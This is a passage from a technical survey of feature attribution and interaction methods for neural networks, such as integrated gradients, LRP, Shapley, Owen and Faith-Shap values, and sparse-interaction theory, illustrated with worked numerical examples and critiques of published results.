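When the conditions fail, the results can be useless. The sigmoid function equals $1/2$ at zero, so $\sigma(z)/z$ is about 50 at $z = 0.01$, and Ancona and colleagues found that $\epsilon$-LRP then concentrated credit on a few features. DeepLIFT loses completeness if the network multiplies units together, as many recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\max(0, x_1 - 1)\cdot\max(0, x_2)$. At $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1, but their version of DeepLIFT gives the attributions $(1, 1)$, which sum to 2.

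They also asked when attributions predict the effect of removing several features. Their property "sensitivity-$n$" requires the attributions of any $n$ features to sum to the drop in output when all $n$ are removed. Occlusion satisfies it for $n = 1$ by definition, and integrated gradients satisfies it for $n = d$. They proved that all their methods satisfy it for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. A single method can satisfy it for every $n$ on a nonlinear model, as occlusion does on $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which has no interactions between features.

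### Fourteen methods as shares of effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the network's output in a Taylor series around the baseline. The terms that contain only feature $j$ add up to its independent effect $\psi(j)$. The terms that contain exactly the features in a set $S$ add up to a joint effect $J(S)$, which equals the Harsanyi dividend of $S$. They prove that fourteen methods have the form

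$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_S w_{i,S}\,J(S).$$

In the paper's example, a network's score for whether a picture shows a study room is $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value gives the book $3 + 2/3$, while occlusion gives it $3 + 2$.

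With free weights, this formula excludes almost nothing, and even $(-5, 7)$ fits it on the small network. Three added principles require that a feature get all of its own independent effect, that a joint effect go only to the features that produce it, and that those features receive all of it. Deng and colleagues find that the Shapley value, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's rescale rule satisfy all three. On the small network, the principles allow every pair of the form $(1 + w,\, 1 - w)$. They rule out occlusion's $(2, 1)$ but allow integrated gradients ($w = 1/3$) and the Shapley value ($w = 1/2$). They also allow $(-5, 7)$ unless the shares must be non-negative.

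The weights can also vary between functions with the same set $S$. For example, integrated gradients splits the joint effect differently for $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$.

Deng and colleagues concede that their theory does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, because these are not differentiable everywhere. The small network outputs 0 everywhere near $(0,0)$, so every term of its Taylor series there is zero, but its output at $(1,1)$ is 2. Deng and colleagues suggest using softplus to gain insight into ReLU networks. But if softplus replaces the ReLU in the small network, the series converges at $(1,1)$ only if the parameter $\alpha$ is below about 1.11, and softplus with such a small $\alpha$ is far from a ReLU. This problem affects gradient methods but not the Shapley value or occlusion, because Harsanyi dividends require only the network's outputs for coalitions.

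Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Explaining by Removing* describes 26 methods without derivatives, using three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the effects of the removals. Occlusion and the Shapley value can share the first two choices and differ only in the summary, as they do on the small network. The framework leaves out methods that never remove a feature, such as the plain gradient.

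### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, cover both gradients and removal, though for only eight methods. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ fitted to the network on altered copies of the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains the allowed simple models, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of the alterations $\xi$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch. For all eight methods, $g$ is linear and its weights are the attributions.

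| Method | How it alters the input | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Output |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the input by a number close to 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, favoring copies near the input | Output |
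| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with weights from Shapley's formula | Output |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature to zero | Drop in output |

KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values by regression. It gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the fitted model $g$ must match the small network's outputs of 0 and 2 on them. The two coefficients of $g$ must therefore sum to 2 while staying as close as possible to 1 and 0, the outputs for single features. The solution is $(3/2,\, 1/2)$, which are the Shapley values. If all coalitions count equally and $g$ has no constant term, the fit is $(4/3,\, 1/3)$, which sums to only $5/3$.

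Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among the methods. If the network is a linear function with weights $w_i$, the explanation should recover those weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do so, while the other five methods return $w_i x_i$. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add noise when the data are continuous, and methods that set features to zero when the data are binary. The test suits a user who wants to know the effect of a small change. A user who asks about contributions, as in the investor's example, needs $w_i x_i$ instead, so failing the test is not a flaw in a method meant to measure contributions.

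They exclude DeepLIFT and LRP because attributions that depend on a network's wiring cannot approximate its function. This reason is too broad for LRP, since on ReLU networks $\epsilon$-LRP is the same as gradient times input, which they include. They also exclude guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks.

Their "no free lunch" theorem uses $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of the input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and take the line from the explained input to that point as the new neighbourhood. The largest error there is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ because every model in $\mathcal{G}$ has a worst-case error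 at least that large.

For the small network on the unit square, with absolute error as the loss, the best linear function with a constant term is $\tfrac43 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 - \tfrac13$, and its error is at most $1/3$. The local formula $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is exact near $(1,1)$ but wrong by 1 at $(0,0)$. The theorem shows that no explanation is best on every neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood used in the proof may be one that no user cares about.

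In 2022, Han and colleagues tested attribution methods on a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features, by altering the features that each method ranked lowest. The gradient and SmoothGrad outperformed the other methods when the researchers added noise to these features, but did worse than them when the researchers set the features to zero. This kind of test therefore favors methods whose neighbourhood is defined by the same kind of alteration.

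*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies how much a user learns about the function from a local explanation. It finds that common local explanations are uninformative under weak or no assumptions about the function, but become informative if the user already knows that the function is simple or robust. On the small network, a user who knows only that the network is piecewise linear learns nothing from the gradient $(2, 1)$ about inputs beyond the current region.

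### Methods that lose the network's decision

Guided backpropagation alters the gradient's backward pass. Like the ordinary gradient, it discards the signal at an inactive ReLU, but it also discards every negative signal. It often produces sharp images, but Nie, Zhang and Patel proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that it roughly recovers the input image instead of explaining the decision.

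Their analysis assumes random weights, and the main idea can be shown with a single patch $p$ of the image. A filter with weights $w$ is active if $w \cdot p > 0$, so the weights of the active filters point, on average, in the direction of $p$. The ordinary gradient adds these weight vectors with positive and negative coefficients, so they largely cancel. Without the negative signals, the vectors add up to approximately a multiple of $p$, whichever class the user wants explained. The proof does not apply directly to trained weights, which are not random, but according to Deng and colleagues' 2025 survey, it led researchers to use the method more cautiously.

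Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test for such failures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attributions before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so the attributions should change. Those from guided backpropagation changed little when the upper layers were randomised.

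*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains further failures. Some versions of LRP pass relevance back only along positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, so all its columns approach multiples of a single vector.

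Suppose each of four layers uses the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Putting all the relevance on one output gives $(0.6,\, 0.4)$ after one layer, and putting it all on the other gives $(0.3,\, 0.7)$. After four layers the results are about $(0.433,\, 0.567)$ and $(0.425,\, 0.575)$, so the attribution is nearly the same for both outputs. Once the product for the lower layers is close to rank one, changing the layers above it affects little except the attribution's overall scale, so the method fails the randomisation test.

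The theorem requires layers that mix relevance among units, because a product of identity matrices never collapses. It doesn't cover DeepLIFT and $\epsilon$-LRP, because they use negative entries.

Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence for a method, because almost any calculation that uses all the weights will change when the weights do. Gradient times input does, even though its attributions for the small network have the wrong sum. Failing the test can also be misleading if people judge similarity by eye, because methods that multiply by the input may keep the outlines of the picture whatever the weights are. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness of such maps comes from the picture itself.

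### How tightly three axioms bind

Taimeskhanov and Garreau explain the similarity among methods by their axioms. They assume completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity. For a model that depends on one feature, completeness and sensitivity already determine the attribution. Linearity extends this to every linear model. For a smooth model, one can take the linear approximation at a point $x_0$ and attribute the remainder $r$ separately:

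$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, r),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With $x_0 = x$ and a zero baseline, the first term is gradient times input.

To bound the second term, they assume that changing the model by at most $\delta$ at every input changes the attribution by at most $L\delta$. On inputs between 0 and 1, they prove

$$\|\phi(x, r)\| \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

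where $M$ is the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives. If the model is linear, $M = 0$ and no freedom remains.

The estimate has no matching lower bound in the paper and can be loose. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input is $(1, 1)$ and the Shapley value is $(1/2,\, 1/2)$, so the two are about 0.71 apart. Here $L = 2$, $d = 2$ and $M = 1$, which gives a bound of 2. Placing $x_0$ at the center of the cube makes the bound four times smaller, because every input is then within $\sqrt{d}/2$ of $x_0$, but the first term is no longer the gradient at the explained input.

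For ReLU networks the bound becomes useless. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the network and then gradually reducing the smoothing, but the second derivatives grow without limit as the smoothing decreases. With softplus at $\alpha = 10$, the small network has $M = 12.5$ and the bound for the Shapley value is 25, more than ten times the network's output.

Integrated gradients is not covered, because it violates the condition on $L$. The function $\delta \sin(n(x_1 - x_2))$ never exceeds $\delta$, yet its integrated gradients at $(1,1)$ are $(n\delta,\, -n\delta)$, which grow without bound as $n$ increases. We can instead compare integrated gradients directly with gradient times input. The gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved, so with a zero baseline the two methods differ by at most $M\sqrt{d}/2$. The function $x_1 x_2$ attains this bound.

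Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive. But the theorem restricts attributions only for nearly linear models, where agreement among methods is hardly a fault. It still allows methods to differ widely on strongly curved models.

### Building attributions from rectangles

Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. It starts with indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. The user decides what attribution each indicator function should get. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model, so linearity and a continuity condition determine the attribution for the whole model. It is always an integral,

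$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ states how much weight each region of inputs has for feature $j$.

In the two-feature example, a feature gets credit for a rectangle if the feature's value lies within the rectangle's range along that feature's axis. The credit is scaled by the rectangle's width along the other axis. The attribution for $x_1$ is therefore the model's output averaged over all values of $x_2$ between 0 and 1, with $x_1$ fixed.

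For a ReLU network and non-negative measures, the integral has a closed form. In each linear region $P$, the network equals $a_P \cdot y + b_P$, so the region contributes its total weight times the network's value at its center of mass:

$$\phi_j = \sum_P \mu_{j,x}(P)\,\bigl(a_P \cdot m_P + b_P\bigr).$$

For $x_1$ in the small network at $(1,1)$, the weight lies on the line $x_1 = 1$, where the unit is always active. The center of mass is $(1, 1/2)$, so the attribution is $2 + 1/2 - 1 = 3/2$. The same calculation for $x_2$ uses the center $(1/2, 1)$ and gives 1.

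The sum is $5/2$, not 2, so this choice violates completeness. It also gives credit to features the model doesn't use. For $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, $x_2$ gets $1/2$, the average of $x_1$. Other measures avoid both problems, including the one that produces the baseline Shapley value, which puts positive and negative weights on the four coalitions. Integrated gradients cannot be written as such an integral because it violates the continuity condition.

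The framework thus replaces a choice of axioms with a choice of measures, but it does not determine which measures are right. The closed form can still require a lot of computation, since a deep network can have an enormous number of linear regions. The framework's software approximates the integral by sampling or by a sum over a grid.

### GRALIS and the limits of a canonical form

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, also represents attributions as integrals and makes a stronger claim: every additive, linear and continuous attribution has a unique canonical form. For each feature, this form is

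$$\phi_i = \int_{\mathcal{Q}} w(q)\,\Delta_i(q)\, d\mu(q).$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ might contain coalitions or points on a path, and $\Delta_i(q)$ is the feature's contribution at $q$.

The proof assumes that $\phi_i$ depends linearly and continuously on $\Delta_i$, then applies the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result that any such dependence is a weighted integral of this kind. The form is therefore unique only once $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\Delta_i$ are chosen for each method and feature, as Fanale acknowledges. The condition as stated also excludes very little, because any method fits the canonical form with a weight of 1 if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a single point and $\Delta_i$ is the finished attribution. Fanale excludes standard Grad-CAM because it is not linear in the network, but the theorem requires linearity in $\Delta_i$.

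The completeness theorem has a similar weakness. It assumes that the contributions at each $q$ sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so completeness follows in one line. Fanale describes the result as a direct application of that assumption.

The actual GRALIS method does not satisfy it. For each coalition $S$ without feature $i$, the method moves $i$ and the members of $S$ together from baseline to input, and credits $i$ with its integrated gradient on that path. It then averages over coalitions with Shapley's weights, optionally multiplied by a kernel that favors inputs near the baseline. Without the kernel, the method gives $x_1$ the average of 1 and $4/3$ on the small network, and $x_2$ the average of 0 and $2/3$. The attribution is $(7/6,\, 1/3)$, which sums to $3/2$ instead of 2.

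Fanale derives this shortfall exactly for multilinear functions, in which no variable appears with a power above one. When $d$ features interact, GRALIS without the kernel distributes only $1/d$ of the interaction among them. In an example with three features, the attributions sum to 8.5 although the output changes by 11. The kernel can also break symmetry, giving different attributions to two features that are interchangeable in the coalition game. In a test on 1,187 images of breast tissue, the sum of the attributions differed from the change in output by about 0.40.

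This formula for the missing credit is the more informative result, because it concerns a specific method and could have turned out differently. Fanale also bounds the sampling error of the computed attributions, but taking more samples only brings them closer to values that are incomplete.

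## How detailed must an explanation be: features, groups or interactions?

All the methods described so far return one number per feature. When several features produce an output jointly, these methods must divide that output among the features or, like GRALIS, lose part of it. An explanation can instead list the joint effects separately. It can also be less detailed and assign credit to whole groups of features, such as regions of an image or sentences of a document.

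### What one number per feature leaves out

An additive explanation adds the same number for a feature in every coalition, so it can reproduce all the network's outputs only if each feature's marginal contribution is the same whichever other features are present. This means that every dividend for two or more features must be zero, and even the small network doesn't meet that condition.

When exact reproduction is impossible, one can still measure how close an explanation $g$ comes:

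$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - g(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average output over all coalitions. A perfect reconstruction has $R^2 = 1$, and predicting the average every time has $R^2 = 0$. The small network's four outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Its Shapley values predict 0, $3/2$, $1/2$ and 2, which gives $R^2 \approx 0.82$. The best additive explanation uses the same two shares but starts from $-1/4$ instead of 0. It is wrong by $1/4$ on every coalition, including the full one, and has $R^2 \approx 0.91$. The improvement costs it completeness.

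Exact Shapley values can do far worse than this. Suppose a model has ten features and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. Each feature gets $1/10$, so the explanation predicts $1/2$ when five features are present, although the score is 1. The score hardly varies between coalitions, so these errors are large relative to its variance, and $R^2$ is about $-280$.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that the full list of dividends has $R^2 = 1$ for any network and any fixed baseline. But for twenty features the list has more than a million entries, about as many as a table of the network's outputs for all coalitions. The dividends are a shorter description only if most of them are close to zero.

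### Merging features changes their credit

The network $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, used above to distinguish the Banzhaf and Shapley values, gives each feature a Shapley value of $1/3$ at $(1,1,1)$. Suppose the analyst treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one feature that is either present or absent as a whole. There are then two players, and the output is nonzero only when both are present, so each gets $1/2$. The merged feature therefore gets less than the total of $2/3$ that $x_1$ and $x_2$ got as separate features.

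The change comes from how the dividends are split. If a set has $k$ members inside the merged group and $m$ outside it, those $k$ members together receive $k/(k+m)$ of the set's dividend before the merger. Afterwards they count as one player and receive $1/(m+1)$. The two shares differ only if $k \ge 2$ and $m \ge 1$, and the group then loses credit if the dividend is positive and gains credit if it is negative.

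Merging features increases their total Shapley value when they can replace each other. Suppose a score is 1 if the third word of a sentence is present together with at least one of the first two, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values of the three words are $(1/6,\, 1/6,\, 2/3)$. Merging the first two words raises their total from $1/3$ to $1/2$.

When users of image and language models add up attributions, the totals can depend on how the software divides the input. Suppose an image model's score depends on both a dog and a ball, and hiding any part of either removes the effect. If a grid cuts the dog into nine patches and leaves the ball in one, the dog's patches together get $9/10$ of the credit. With one region per object, the dog gets $1/2$. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a rare name may take three tokens where a common word takes one. If the score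 requires all four tokens, the name gets $3/4$ of the credit when the features are tokens and $1/2$ when they are words.

Guillermo Owen proposed a remedy in 1977. The Owen value averages marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. For the three-feature network with groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, four of the six orders qualify, and the values are $(1/4,\, 1/4,\, 1/2)$. In every game, a group's total equals what it would get as a single merged feature, which is $1/2$ for the first group here. An explanation can therefore show credit for objects and for the patches within them, with the patch values adding up to each object's total. The Owen value also needs fewer coalitions than the Shapley value, because at most one group is incomplete at a time. For 16 features in four groups of four, it uses 464 coalitions instead of 65,536.

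Owen values make the levels of an explanation consistent with each other, but they violate Shapley's symmetry axiom. The three features play identical roles in the network, yet $x_3$ gets twice as much as each of the others because it is alone in its group. Grouping $x_2$ with $x_3$ instead would give the larger share to $x_1$, so anyone using Owen values still has to justify the groups.

### Stopping at pairs or triples

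An explanation can report interactions only up to a maximum order $\ell$, where the order of an interaction is the number of features in it. This is a compromise between reporting $d$ numbers and reporting $2^d - 1$. With 20 features and $\ell = 2$, the list has 210 entries. Anyone defining such an index must decide how to handle dividends of order higher than $\ell$.

The oldest such index is the Shapley interaction index. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula for a pair, following Grabisch and Roubens (1999):

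$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket measures how much the two features' joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate contributions. On average, the features complement each other if the index is positive and are partly redundant if it is negative. The index can be zero even when the features interact, because a complementary effect in some coalitions can cancel a redundant effect in others.

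Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, collect formulas that express the main indices in terms of dividends $a(T)$. The Shapley interaction index of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}.$$

The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced in 2020, equals the dividend $a(S)$ for every set smaller than $\ell$. For sets of exactly $\ell$ features it is

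$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} a(T) \Big/ \binom{|T|}{\ell}.$$

Each higher-order dividend is split equally among all its subsets of size $\ell$. Faith-Shap, by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), chooses the interaction values by regression. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes the index as the best approximation of the coalition outputs by interactions of order $\ell$ or less, with errors weighted as in KernelSHAP.

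The three-feature network shows how they differ. It has a single dividend, of order three, and here $\ell = 2$:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum | Predicted output with one feature | With two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | – | – |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/6 |

All three indices are linear, treat interchangeable features alike and assign zero to null players. They differ in the remaining axiom. Grabisch and Roubens require a recursive property, under which the interaction of two features must equal the Shapley value of one when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the example, this difference is $1/2 - 0$. The property gives each number a clear meaning, but the numbers no longer sum to the output.

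Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both restore completeness. Shapley–Taylor adds a rule about unanimity games, under which a joint effect of more than $\ell$ features goes only to sets of the maximum order, $\ell$. Its lower-order values are therefore pure dividends, but a pair's value can change when the analyst raises $\ell$ from 2 to 3. Faith-Shap instead requires the best fit, and its squared error on the example is half that of Shapley–Taylor. This fit gives each feature $-1/6$, although no feature ever lowers the output. Someone who wants to predict how the network responds to masking has reason to prefer Faith-Shap, but a user who reads the entries one by one could easily misunderstand the minus sign.

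### Shapley values and additive models

A generalised additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, such as $h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2)$. Statisticians like these models because they can plot each function. With a fixed baseline $x'$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ in such a model is $h_1(x_1) - h_1(x_1')$, so plotting this value against $x_1$ for many inputs gives the curve $h_1$, shifted by a constant.

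Bordt and von Luxburg extended this connection to interactions in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and Back* (2023). They recursively defined $n$-Shapley values, where $n$ is the maximum order of interaction in the explanation, not the number of players. For $n = 2$, each pair gets its Shapley interaction index, and each feature gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of the indices of the pairs that contain it. Witter and colleagues, who apply the same recursion to do-Shapley values, note that order 1 gives ordinary Shapley values and the highest order gives the dividends. On the three-feature network, the 2-Shapley values happen to equal Faith-Shap's. On the corresponding four-feature network, each pair gets $1/3$ under 2-Shapley values but $3/10$ under Faith-Shap.

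Bordt and von Luxburg proved that $n$-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover any additive model whose terms involve at most $n$ features. With a fixed baseline, this is because a term that involves at most $n$ features cannot contribute to the dividend of a set of more than $n$ features, so there are no higher-order dividends to redistribute.

The small network needs $n = 2$. On inputs between 0 and 1 with a baseline of zeros, it is the sum of $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - 1)$, a function of $x_2$ that is always zero, and a remainder that depends on both features. At $(1,1)$ these terms equal 1, 0 and 1, the three dividends. The ordinary Shapley value of $x_1$ is the first term plus half of the remainder. For inputs with $x_1 = 1$, it rises from 1 to $3/2$ as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, so a plot against $x_1$ shows a vertical spread of points instead of a curve. The spread shows that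 an interaction exists, but not which features take part in it.

### Do trained networks have few large interactions?

If most of a real network's dividends were negligible, a short list of the others could reproduce its outputs for nearly all coalitions. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has pursued this idea since 2021. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) reports early experiments with networks trained on tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes. Li and Zhang called an interaction salient if its size exceeded 5% of the largest one, and found about 20 to 80 per input.

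*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, by Ren and colleagues, gives conditions under which this must happen. Let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average output over all coalitions of $m$ features, measured from the output of the empty coalition. The conditions are:

1. No interaction involves more than $M$ features.
2. The average $\bar u^{(m)}$ never falls as $m$ grows.
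3. For some constant $p$, the average with $m'$ features is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times the average with $m$ features, for every $m' \le m$.

The third condition limits how sharply the score may drop when features are hidden. With $p = 1$, half the features must produce at least half the score on average. The small network's average score is $1/2$ with one feature and 2 with both, so it meets the condition only when $p \ge 2$.

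The proof uses the sum $A^{(k)}$ of all dividends of order $k$. A given set of $k$ features lies inside a fraction $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{d}{k}$ of the coalitions of size $m$, so

$$\bar u^{(m)} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}\, A^{(k)}.$$

The conditions on the averages therefore limit the sums $A^{(k)}$, which grow roughly like $d^{\,p}$, with a correction $\delta$ to the exponent. Positive and negative dividends may cancel in these sums. If $|A^{(k)}|$ is a fraction $\eta$ of the sum of the dividends' absolute values, that sum is $|A^{(k)}|/\eta$, so at most $|A^{(k)}|/(\eta\tau)$ dividends can exceed a threshold $\tau$ in absolute value.

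Ren and colleagues tested the theory on three language models of the time with 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each sentence as features. There were 1,024 possible interactions per sentence:

| Model | Sentences meeting condition 2 | Salient interactions (average) | Theoretical bound (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

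The estimated $p$ was between about 0.9 and 1.5. Sentences that violated condition 2 had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average. That is still few compared with 1,024, so the condition is evidently not necessary for sparsity.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests because of $\eta$. If 18 of the 36 pairs among nine features have a dividend of $+1$ and the other 18 have $-1$, then $A^{(2)} = 0$, and every average is the same as if no pair interacted, so the conditions on averages cannot exclude such a network. Finding $\eta$ requires computing all the dividends, and then one can count the large ones directly. The result is best read as an explanation of why sparsity is common when cancellation is limited.

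Ren and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails. A network that checks whether a string has an even or odd number of ones depends on every feature in every coalition. Random noise in the outputs is also a problem, because the dividend of ten features combines 1,024 outputs with alternating signs, which makes independent noise 32 times larger in the dividend than in a single output.

A third case is an OR. If any one of ten blue patches is enough to recognise the sky, all 1,023 dividends equal $+1$ or $-1$. Later papers from the group therefore add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member of a set is present. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) split the output into two parts, describing one with AND interactions (the ordinary dividends) and the other with OR interactions. The sky example then needs only one term.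 The researchers found an average of 21.8 salient interactions for images of handwritten digits and 45.6 for small colour photographs.

With the extension, descriptions are no longer unique, because they contain about twice as many numbers as there are coalition outputs. One description that reproduces all four outputs of the small network gives 1 to $x_1$ and 1 to the pair as an AND. Another gives $-1$ to $x_2$, 2 to the pair as an AND and 1 to the pair as an OR. Cheng and colleagues' procedure searches for the sparsest description, which here is the first. They concede that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions together, and that it is hard to check whether a real network meets the conditions of the earlier proof.

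*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) presents the newest version of the theory, which covers AND and OR interactions. It requires that the average output rise with the number of features present and that its rate of increase not change abruptly. The number of salient interactions is then at most $M/(\eta\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $\eta$ again measures cancellation and $M$ here is the solution of an optimisation problem. Zhang, Ren and Lou computed $M$ for 10,000 randomly drawn sequences of averages per setting instead of deriving a general formula. They measured $\eta$ rather than bounding it, and found it above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image networks.

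Their experiments covered image networks, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of roughly 2,000 interactions for most models. With only the 100 largest interactions, $R^2$ over all masked versions of the inputs was 0.997.

### What the counts depend on

These impressive reconstructions describe games with only nine or ten players. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, used the ten most active ones as features and left the rest unmasked. For text, they selected meaningful phrases by hand. Merging features automatically shortens the list of interactions, because the dividends of interactions that become identical are added together. In the example with the repeated word, the dividends of $\{1,3\}$,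 $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ are 1, 1 and $-1$, and merging features 1 and 2 replaces all three with a single dividend of 1. Finding few interactions among ten phrases therefore does not imply that there are few among the hundreds of words in a document.

The baseline matters just as much. Moving the small network's baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1/2,\, 0)$ changes its dividends from 1, 0 and 1 to 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction disappears. In their 2021 paper, Ren, Li and colleagues adjusted the baseline to make the dividends sparser, which never harms the reconstruction. Part of the sparsity then comes from the chosen baseline rather than the network. Similarly, when a method searches for the sparsest mixture of AND and OR terms, part of the sparsity comes from the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this search favors sparsity and that other representations of a network's patterns are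 possible.

A threshold relative to the largest interaction can also mislead. If one dividend is 1 and 900 others are 0.04 each, only the first is salient at a 5% threshold, but the others sum to 36. The reconstruction test with 100 terms would reveal this but the count would not, so the $R^2$ of 0.997 is better evidence than any number of salient interactions.

Li and Zhang raised a more basic doubt, that dividends might be a mathematical transformation with no meaning for the network. They argued that meaningful interactions should recur across inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 photographs of people with glasses, using nine parts of the face as features. The 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in an average photograph. For 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes, they covered 68.7%. A random choice of 100 interactions would cover only about 10%,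 so the interactions are not arbitrary. But recurrence doesn't show that the network computes its output by detecting them one by one, because two networks with the same outputs for every coalition have the same dividends even if their internal computations differ.

### Finding interactions in long texts

Computing all dividends is out of the question for a text of several hundred words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which again finds sparse interactions in language models, points to algorithms that search for the large ones directly. One of them looks for dividends, but Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because dividends amplify noise. Their own method, SPEX, searches for the coefficients of a Fourier transform instead:

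$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

The small network's coefficients are $3/4$ for the empty set, $-3/4$ for $x_1$, $-1/4$ for $x_2$ and $1/4$ for the pair. They contain the same information as the dividends and can be converted into Shapley values or any of the indices above, but small errors in the network's outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients are divided among 256 bins and summed within each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To identify it, SPEX repeats the queries with shifted masks. A shift reverses a coefficient's sign if it changes an odd number of the features in that coefficient's set, so the pattern of signs over many shifts acts as a code word for the set. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to protect digital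 messages, so SPEX can read the code word even when smaller coefficients disturb it. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the bins again.

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to film reviews and a small language model that rates their sentiment. They used 16,128 queries for the shortest reviews and 43,008 for the longest. For up to 14 words, evaluating every coalition would take fewer. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per review:

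| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Shap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 |
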